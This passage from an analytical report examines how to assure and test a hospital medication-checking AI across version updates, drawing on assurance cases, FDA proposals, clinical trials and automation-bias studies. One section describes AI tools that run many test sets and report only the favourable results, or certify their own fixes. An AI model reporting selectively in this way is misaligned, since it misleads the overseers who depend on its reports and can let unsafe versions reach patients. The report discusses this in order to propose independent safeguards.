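Neither proposal has been tested on a problem like the hospital's. Lee and colleagues did apply their approach to a real type of system, a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people scoring bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8% of the time, a difference of less than one bid. More importantly for updates, the study used a different pattern, meant for tasks without a known right answer, and did not take an assurance case through a change of version.

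The continuous-evolution pattern, as written, also has two weaknesses. The first is the phrase "no statistically significant degradation", because a small test can easily miss a real decline. If version 2 truly caught 75% of serious errors instead of 80%, and the hospital tested each version on a separate set of 200 errors, it would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the new version is not much worse. Second, none of the four supports mentions the people who use the system, so a hospital that followed the pattern literally could approve version 2 without noticing that its pharmacists now found a third of the unflagged errors instead of half.

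Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrated their markings with a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows when radiation rises and stops when the level becomes critical. They worked with mathematical models of the robot and wrote a program that rebuilds part of the assurance case whenever an engineer changes and saves the properties to be checked. Their work covered only the design phase. They inserted the markings by hand and left monitoring during use, updates after release and components that learn to future work.

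That leaves out most of what the hospital needs. The robot's safety controller had 209 possible states, and software could check every one. Nobody can list a language model's states this way, so the hospital has to rely on samples of prescriptions. The paper also names several ways to calculate a confidence score but implements none. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists poor handling of confidence and uncertainty among the established criticisms of assurance cases. For now, the hospital would do better to reopen a claim when a measured rate, such as the share of correct flags that pharmacists act on, crosses a limit.

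The hospital can apply the simpler idea behind the markings without special software, by keeping a list of claims with a version and a status beside each. It can also test whether the list works. Dykstra suggests deliberately changing something, such as altering a prompt or removing a data feed, and timing how long the organisation takes to recognise which claims the change affects. He calls this delay "invalidation latency". A pharmacy could change the drug-interaction table on a test copy of the checker and see how long it takes anybody to reopen claim 1, if anybody does.

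### AMLAS and dynamic safety cases

Both proposals build on older work. The best-known method for machine learning is set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021). It is a process for building the safety case alongside the model, with six stages covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) independently applies the process to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

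In a fuller and more recent account, a 2025 journal article, Paterson and colleagues say that the deployment stage applies again whenever somebody updates the component. They also describe a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use exposed a hazard that nobody had identified during design: the tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the map. The team had to reconsider its original list of hazards. An assurance case may therefore need reopening even when nobody has updated the component.

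AMLAS only partly fits the medication checker. Paterson and colleagues state that they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Several stages require detailed knowledge of the training data and process, which a company that rents a foundation model usually does not have. The maker of the mammography program Transpara could follow all six stages each time it retrains the program, but the maker of the checker could follow mainly those on scope, requirements, verification and deployment.

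Researchers have since extended the method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has also published the BIG argument, which covers the whole system and its social setting, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. That wider scope suits a pharmacy better because the case can include claims about pharmacists.

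Dynamic safety cases address upkeep more directly. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea that engineers should keep revising the case as evidence arrives from operation, and illustrated it with an example from aviation. The traditional view, as described in the slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), is that having to update an argument after a system enters service implies that the argument was invalid from the start. That view is too harsh for the checker. The first version of claim 3 was true of version 1 and became false because the software around the pharmacists changed.

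The 2023 slides still present the NASA work as ongoing. Later research has applied the idea to advanced AI models and to robots that work beside people (cobots), but *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* says that practical applications "remain scarce". The reasons Lee and colleagues give include the large volume of operational data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically, and the lack of common standards. A hospital with five claims and a few updates a year can avoid most of these difficulties by revising its case by hand.

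### Cases written to reassure

An assurance case that is kept up to date can still have been wrong from the start. In 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce and had "missed the key dangers". *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

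The same mistake is easy to make with software updates. One example argument in Lee and colleagues' paper is that two earlier versions of a language model have been in safe use for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, so it is safe too. The paper warns that this reasoning depends on how representative the tests are, but a tired quality manager could still paste the argument into the assurance case at every update without looking for anything new.

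In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed further faults of military safety cases, including excessive length, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that covered only process. He had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none. The new name did not catch on, but *Safety Cases* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2023) still requires a safety case throughout a system's life.

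Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better practice would be enough. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the main statement of her critique. Her central objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will nearly always find a way to do so. In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) contrasted making such an argument with following a required process, where the author cannot choose what to show the regulator.

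Other specialists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same mailing list reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, and noted that some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. This is one person's experience, and biased people may not notice their own bias. Leveson's remedy also has a weakness. Haddon-Cave counted process audits among the things that went wrong, and people can follow every required step and still miss a fuel leak.

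Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison cannot show whether safety cases work, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any form of regulation. There is also little evidence in favour of safety cases. Sujan et al. (2016) looked at the use of safety cases across industries and in health care, and cite studies that found little proof of their value to regulators. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* reviews existing research and describes how researchers could better answer open questions, including how to appraise evidence against the needs of safety assurance.

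The most practical reply is to make somebody responsible for attacking the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a standard form for defeaters, and its team held two workshops where British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for them. The hospital could ask a pharmacist from another hospital to spend a day looking for defeaters in its five claims. For each defeater, the hospital's team would record whether it had answered the objection, accepted the remaining risk or left the claim open.

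The first defeater in the hospital's table shows why this is worth a day. If the test set came from the pharmacy's own records, it would contain only errors that somebody had caught. In a typical week, the checker and the pharmacists together catch 180 errors, and version 1 flags 160 of them. On that test set, version 1 would score 89% instead of its true 80%, even though nobody had reported anything false. To answer the objection, the hospital would need experts to reread a random sample of prescriptions, including ones that nobody had questioned.

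Leveson's point about choice also suggests a rule for updates. The hospital should settle the test set and the pass marks before it sees any results from version 2, and put every result into the case, including the bad ones. This combines a written argument with the kind of required process she prefers.

### Evidence that AI selected or wrote

All these safeguards assume that people produce the evidence. In October 2026, Dykstra argued that this assumption is failing, because AI tools now select, summarise and write much of the material in an assurance case. For example, a programming assistant may fix a fault, write and run the tests for its own fix, and summarise the results. Dykstra calls it "a polished form of self-attestation" if the same tool then certifies that the results are sufficient.

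Selective reporting alone can make an inadequate version appear to pass. Suppose version 2 actually catches 76% of serious errors, below the 78% in claim 1. On a test set of 200 errors, it has roughly a 28% chance of reaching the pass mark by luck. An automated tool that tries five such sets and reports only the best result would report a pass about 80% of the time. A person could cheat in the same way, but a tool may run hundreds of tests overnight and include only the favourable ones in its summary, even if nobody intended to deceive.

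Labels raise a similar problem. If another language model is used to label the serious errors in test prescriptions, it may miss the same errors as the checker. For example, if it recognises 170 of 200 serious errors, including all 160 that version 1 flags, the checker will appear to catch 94% of serious errors when it actually catches 80%.

Dykstra proposes separating the tool that does the work from the means of checking it. The hospital could use tests that existed before the update, keep the labels and pass marks where the maker's tools cannot edit them, and ask an independent reviewer to try to disprove the result. He warns that a second model with the same prompts, data and incentives adds little independence. The separation should be stricter when more is at stake, so it matters more for automatic releases than for the wording of a minor warning.

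Excluding AI from upkeep altogether would be hard to justify, because the work is tedious and people neglect it. Lee and colleagues report that language models can already draft parts of a safety case, although they struggle with accuracy and with tracing evidence unless a person reviews the draft. The hospital could let an AI tool reopen claims by itself but allow only a person to close them. Reopening a claim by mistake would waste a pharmacist's afternoon, which is less serious than the risk of letting an unsafe version into use by wrongly closing one.

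## Gathering evidence before first use

Before version 1 of the medication checker goes live, someone has to produce the test reports cited in the hospital's assurance case. Some reports take an afternoon to produce and others take years. The quick ones mostly cover the software alone, but the hospital also needs to know what pharmacists do with the flags and whether patients are harmed less as a result.

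The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper offers a convenient order. It starts with benchmarking, which means running the product on a fixed set of test questions with known answers. "Clinical confirmation" follows, and Innolitics lists its five approaches in rising order of rigour: tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, sessions with actors who play patients, clinicians' judgement of real cases, and prospective studies. Shadow deployment means running a system on live cases without letting its output affect the work. A pharmacy has little use for actors, which leaves these steps:

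| Step | The software | The pharmacists | The patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether its answers on doses and interactions are right, and how consistently | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test on past prescriptions | How many known errors from this hospital it flags | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shadow deployment | How it handles current prescriptions at full volume | What they catch without it | A baseline for later comparison |
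| Expert adjudication | How many flags are right, and what it misses | Whether their final decisions are right | An estimate of likely harm |
| Prospective trial | Little that is new | How their work changes when they see the flags | Whether fewer of them come to harm |

Many makers stop after the first two. In an earlier request for comments, the FDA noted that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks. According to Medical Device Network, the agency thinks such tests give a baseline but do not predict behaviour in real use. Under the discussion paper, not every product would need a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter. That seems right for a checker that only raises flags while pharmacists still read every prescription. Releasing prescriptions automatically requires more evidence, including the count of clean cases.

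### The argument over "competency"

The FDA's "competency-based approach" borrows from the licensing of doctors. Like a licensing exam, it would sample the important abilities instead of covering every possible situation. Innolitics counts ten such abilities in the paper. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope and expressing uncertainty. Others include clinical knowledge, arithmetic such as adjusting a dose for kidney function, and consistent results when a question is repeated or reworded.

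The test would cover what the FDA, quoted by Eglovitch, calls "the final user-facing device, as configured", so a model supplier's own scores would not be enough.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to show how well a product performs defined tasks, where it is unreliable, and what they have done about that. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification (does the product meet its specification?) and validation (does it meet its users' needs?). She adds that the paper does not explain how to derive pass marks for a product whose output varies. In the United States, where states license doctors, some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks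 Legal Concerns*.

Some of this disagreement is about wording, since several of the ten abilities are already close to the tasks the Chamber wants. The more serious problem is that an examiner can infer less from an AI model's pass than from a person's. A pharmacist who can work out a difficult dose for a kidney patient can almost certainly tell milligrams from grams, so examiners don't need to test that separately, but they can't safely assume the same of an AI model.

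*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. A common score, pass@k, counts a question as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k tries. The exam uses pass^k, which requires success on every try, and extends it to close variants of the same question. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each try has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 73% chance of succeeding all three times.

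The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeat and variant, they averaged 86%. The questions were chosen from those that some model had already got wrong, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary easy work. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is more worrying for a checker that reads scanned prescriptions than for one that reads typed ones.

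The medication checker's 80% catch rate has the same ambiguity. Version 1 might flag the same 160 errors on every run and always miss the same 40, or each of the 200 might have an 80% chance of being flagged on each run. Running every prescription twice would catch no more errors in the first case. In the second, it would catch 96% of them but also raise more false alarms. The hospital can find out which is true by running its 1,200 past errors through the checker several times. The comparison with licensing is therefore still useful, provided that the exam includes easy questions and repeats them.

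A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions in training. The FDA's paper lists this "contamination" among the problems with public tests. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering whether independent bodies could maintain test sets, which would make it easier to keep them secret. A hospital with its own test set should check that its contract forbids the supplier from training on the prescriptions the hospital sends.

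### From past prescriptions to live ones

A test on past prescriptions is easy to set up because the cases already exist, but the stored records may include information added after the doctor prescribed, such as a pharmacist's correction or a later blood result. The tester has to restore each record to the state it was in when the checker would have read it. Otherwise the checker will seem to find errors that the later information had already revealed.

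Shadow deployment avoids this because the prescriptions are new. In a shadow week, version 1 would silently mark 1,000 prescriptions, and experts could read them all and confirm 160 serious errors. Finding the 40 errors it missed would be much harder, because they are scattered among the 9,000 prescriptions it didn't mark. Suppose the experts read a random quarter of those, 2,250, and find ten errors. That suggests 40 missed errors a week, but given chance the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 74, which puts the catch rate between 68% and 89%. At three minutes each, reading the 3,250 prescriptions would take about 160 hours. Four such weeks would take 650 hours and narrow the range to between 75% and 85%.

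Even a perfect shadow test would not show whether pharmacists act on the flags. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, found a way to use shadow mode to study whether its clinicians act on warnings. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the notes of each visit to a language model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they may then ignore it.

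*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for their colleagues. Managers could therefore count how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning. After a month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so the problem was that clinicians often did not act on them, which testing the model alone would not have revealed.

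Korom and colleagues then had a panel of 108 doctors rate a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These are large effects, but the doctors were rating notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the ratings more than the care. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%. The FDA's paper suggests that a language model used as a judge should be as independent of the product's maker and the model's developer as a human judge would be. By that standard, GPT-4.1 should not judge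 a product that runs on GPT-4o, because OpenAI developed both, and the doctors' lower figures are the ones to use.

### Testing the product with its users

Usability validation tests whether the intended users can do the job safely with the finished product. The main references for medical devices are the international standard IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended in 2020) and the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. Under both, a maker should begin with the users' tasks and test early designs before validating the final one.

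Task analysis breaks the work into steps and asks how each could go wrong. The FDA's guidance calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. At the example hospital, pharmacists have at least four critical tasks:

- correcting the prescription after a true flag
- finding a serious error that has no flag
- deciding on a case that the checker hands over
- noticing that the checker has stopped working

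A maker could easily forget the last one, because a broken checker that raises no flags looks the same as a quiet morning.

Early tests, which the standard calls formative, try an unfinished design with a few people to find faults while they are easy to fix. Penda's first design showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Showing a green tick solved this problem. The designers had also considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Another fault was that acknowledging a warning triggered a check of half-written notes, which produced more warnings.

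In the final, or summative, test, people who resemble the real users try the finished product under realistic conditions and without help. The FDA's guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. With 15, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one user in 50 has a 26% chance. The test is therefore likely to expose common problems, but it is a poor way to measure how often problems occur.

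This matters for claim 3 in the hospital's assurance case, that pharmacists find at least 45% of the errors the checker misses. The evidence was that they found 150 of 300 in practice sessions. If 15 pharmacists each had 20 errors to find, the plausible range is 44% to 56% at best, and wider if some pharmacists are much better than others. The hospital needs more participants before it can rely on the claim. It also can't make the sessions fully realistic, because in real work one unflagged prescription in 225 contains a serious error, and a pharmacist would have to read about 4,500 to come across 20.

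Some faults appear only in live use. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found the tool too slow to be useful, because far more requests were reaching the model at once than before. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A shadow run at full volume would probably have exposed the delay earlier. Penda also rewrote prompts that asked for tests its clinics did not offer, adjusted thresholds, and coached clinicians who wrote up their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

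Each change to the prompts or thresholds made a new version, so Penda sensibly treated that month as a separate induction period. From March it added peer champions and personal coaching, and told each clinician how they compared with colleagues in acting on warnings. The tool's effect grew, but only clinicians who had the tool received this attention, so the ratings reflect the combined effect of AI Consult and the extra management effort. A clinic that installs the software and only emails staff about it should expect a smaller effect.

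### What two trials found

A randomised trial of "an almost identical tool" at Penda began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because clinicians cannot forget the tool's advice when they see their next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in its main analysis. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

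Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the first group and only 401 in the second. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range of 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant difference, and its results make a large benefit unlikely.

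The notes improved, as in the first study. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Nobody offered them incentives to use the tool this time, which may have weakened its effect. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does.

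The trial's size also limited what it could detect. Even if patients of the same clinician were no more alike than any others, it would have needed about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice what it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. For deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that put the total above 100,000 patients. Epocrates quotes Bilal Mateen, a co-author, as saying that it is "much more challenging" to turn better decisions into measurable benefit for patients.

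The example hospital would face the same difficulty. Suppose that 60 serious errors a week would reach patients without the checker, against 20 with it, and that one in 20 of these errors leads to a hospital admission. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in admissions would need about 157,000 prescriptions, or almost 16 weeks of the pharmacy's entire work. A trial that counted errors instead would need 7,800 prescriptions, less than a week's worth, but experts would have to reread every one. The shorter trial is the practical choice for a pharmacy, though it would not show how much harm the prevented errors would have done.

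Breast screening is better suited to a trial of outcomes, because it looks for one disease and doctors eventually learn which cancers it missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, AI software sent each examination to either one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

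The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. A fall in this rate suggests that the software finds dangerous cancers earlier, whereas a rise in cancers found at screening can partly reflect slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI, because the software also saves radiologists' time. The plausible range for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so AI-supported screening stayed within that limit. The range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups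 correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Earlier results had shown 44% less reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

These results strongly support the combination of radiologists and software that the trial tested, but a clinic that buys the software now may get a different combination.

### How trial evidence ages

Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports that the Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara. The last woman joined in December 2022, and the interval cancer results were published just over three years later. Faster publication could have saved only part of that time, because an interval cancer can take two years to become apparent. Transpara has since reached at least version 2.1, which Larsen and colleagues compared with 1.7 in 2026. ScreenPoint Medical,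 which makes Transpara, cites the trial in *MASAI RCT* while promoting the software for both two- and three-dimensional mammograms. A buyer should ask which version the contract covers and what evidence connects that version to 1.7.0.

The Penda evidence became outdated even faster. GPT-4.1 did not exist when clinicians began using the tool in January 2025, but by July Korom and colleagues were using that model to rate the visits. The trial's results came out in June 2026, 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. That is plausible on average, but upgrades can make individual results worse.

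Even the exact model the trial tested is unclear. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled in April, so either an earlier release handled those patients or the label is wrong. Anyone who wants to connect a later version to this trial would first have to find out which.

A 16-week trial of the medication checker would last longer than the 60 days' notice a supplier may give before withdrawing a model. The FDA anticipated the general problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), where it observed that these devices often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

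Some of the evidence from a trial remains valid when the model changes. The medication checker's benefit depends on three steps: the checker flags errors, pharmacists correct them, and fewer patients come to harm. Evidence about the flags applies only to the version tested. Evidence about how pharmacists use the checker remains valid until the flags or the missed errors change noticeably. How often a tenfold overdose of a given medicine harms a patient does not depend on the software, so the hospital can keep using that evidence for years.

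### Carrying evidence to the next version

Re-benchmarking is the easiest way to update the first link. The maker runs the new version on the original tests and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper suggests doing this periodically after a product is on the market. Re-benchmarking takes hours or days, but it doesn't involve the pharmacists. The test also becomes less useful over time, as prescribing changes and developers tune the product to familiar questions, so the maker should add new cases each time.

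Tests of people also need updating when the model changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) deals with exams in which candidates may use AI. Some questions work only because the model makes a typical mistake that a careful person would correct. If a new model doesn't make that mistake, a candidate can pass by copying its answer. The paper recommends treating a new model as a new exam, which means checking every question again, dropping those that no longer test anything, and using shared "anchor" questions to put scores from the old and new exams on one scale.

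The hospital can use the 30 errors a week that both versions miss as anchors in its practice sessions. Pharmacists find 10 of those 30 with either version, which confirms that the fall in claim 3 from 50% to 33% did not come from careless checking.

A bridging study goes further. Drug regulators use the term for a small study that lets them apply a trial from one region to patients in another. For software, a bridging study would extend a trial's results from the tested version to the current one. The maker would rerun the trial's stored cases, find where the two versions differ, and then test users for a few weeks on whatever has changed. Larsen and colleagues' comparison of the two Transpara versions covers the software part of such a study, but it doesn't show how radiologists read with version 2.1.

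Bridging works well when the versions differ little. Suppose a trial had shown that version 1 keeps 40 serious errors a week from reaching patients, and a new version misses five of those errors. Even if pharmacists caught none of the five and the new version had no advantages, it would still prevent 35 a week, as long as pharmacists otherwise worked as before. If half the flags changed, it would be hard to defend the assumption that pharmacists would work as before, and the hospital would need new evidence about them.

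The most ambitious option is a platform trial, which keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of Covid-19 treatments this way. A group of hospitals could keep randomising pharmacists or shifts to work with or without the checker, adding each new version as it came out. The hospitals would set up the ethics approval, data collection and expert panel only once. They should compare each version with pharmacists working without the checker in the same months, because a comparison with last year's results would mix up the software's effects with those of changes in staff and patients.

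This would be expensive, and once staff believe that the checker works, they may refuse to work without it. A single version may also be withdrawn before enough patients have taken part in the trial to measure harm. The hospitals could pool the results from all the versions, which would show whether patients benefit from a checker that its maker keeps updating. A regulator or a health service deciding whether to pay for such products would arguably find this more useful than a verdict on one version. A pooled result could still hide a bad version among several good ones, so the hospitals would also need to count errors separately for each version.

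## Designing the professional's review so that it catches errors

The benefit of the pharmacists' review is the errors it removes minus any it introduces, and the review takes time. In the example hospital, pharmacists spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged prescriptions and 30 seconds on each of the 9,000 others. That is 33 hours a week on flagged prescriptions and 75 on the others, for a total of about 108 hours, or three full-time jobs.

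Pharmacists make 160 corrections in the 33 hours they spend on flagged prescriptions, or one every 12.5 minutes, but only 20 in the 75 hours they spend on unflagged ones, or one every 3 hours and 45 minutes. A manager who needs to save money will therefore look for savings in the unflagged prescriptions first. Cutting each of those checks to ten seconds would reduce the 75 hours to 25. Ten seconds is enough to read the medicine and the dose but not to look up a kidney test, so the check may become nominal, although the record would still show a pharmacist's approval on every prescription. If pharmacists then caught a fifth of the unflagged errors instead of half, 32 a week would reach patients, which is above the hospital's own limit of 30.

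A pharmacy that rosters 58 hours a week for the work will get ten-second checks, even if nobody chose them and whatever its written procedure requires. A legal duty to review each prescription does not change this, because the pharmacy is still 50 hours short.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead a pharmacist to accept a wrong recommendation, for example by changing a correct dose that the checker flagged, or to miss an error that the checker didn't flag. The two mistakes need separate tests, and a design that reduces one may not reduce the other.

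Most experiments have looked at wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

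Those scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with flawed recommendations, scores on those three fell by about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation would still tend to do worse than one who received a correct answer, so the 14-point difference includes both the harm done by bad advice and the benefit missed by not getting good advice.

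An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The loss of good advice can hardly explain the whole drop. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and clinics would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

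*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because nine readers saw the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had AI marks for aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected readers completely here and only partially in the mammography experiment, but 30 readings per group are too few to establish whether the protection is complete.

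The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the system gives it. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, while pathologists changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477. Even if all 120 AI errors had turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one, corrections would have outnumbered new errors by about four to one.

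The medication checker is at the other extreme, since 840 of its 1,000 weekly flags are false alarms. Pharmacists reject so many flags that they are probably more likely to dismiss a correct one than to act on a false one.

Errors without a warning are harder to catch. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. Each time, 13 to 15 of the doctors missed them, epocrates reports, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Only one doctor sent no errors, according to Medical Economics.

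Reviewers caught a larger share of errors in other studies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one in which clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in clinical notes when they had the source document beside them, and another in which radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports. Human review did better still in *For the record*, where it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six doctors deleted an AI draft's description of a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received.

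The difference probably comes from what the reviewer can compare the text with. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, and a doctor who has just read the patient's records may notice an invented splint. A pharmacist who sees a wrong but plausible dose has no such clue, and must look up the patient's weight or kidney function to catch the error.

Reviewers' expectations may also affect whether they catch errors. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated scores in a trivia quiz. Before receiving any feedback, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI system to beat them by 3.0. Professionals may be less modest about their own field, but a reviewer who expects the system to do better has little reason to look for what it missed.

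### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Someone who relies on an AI system for long enough may become worse at the work itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

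Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, an academic quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

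A Norwegian trial found no clear evidence that using AI caused a lasting loss of skill in detecting polyps. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest decline.

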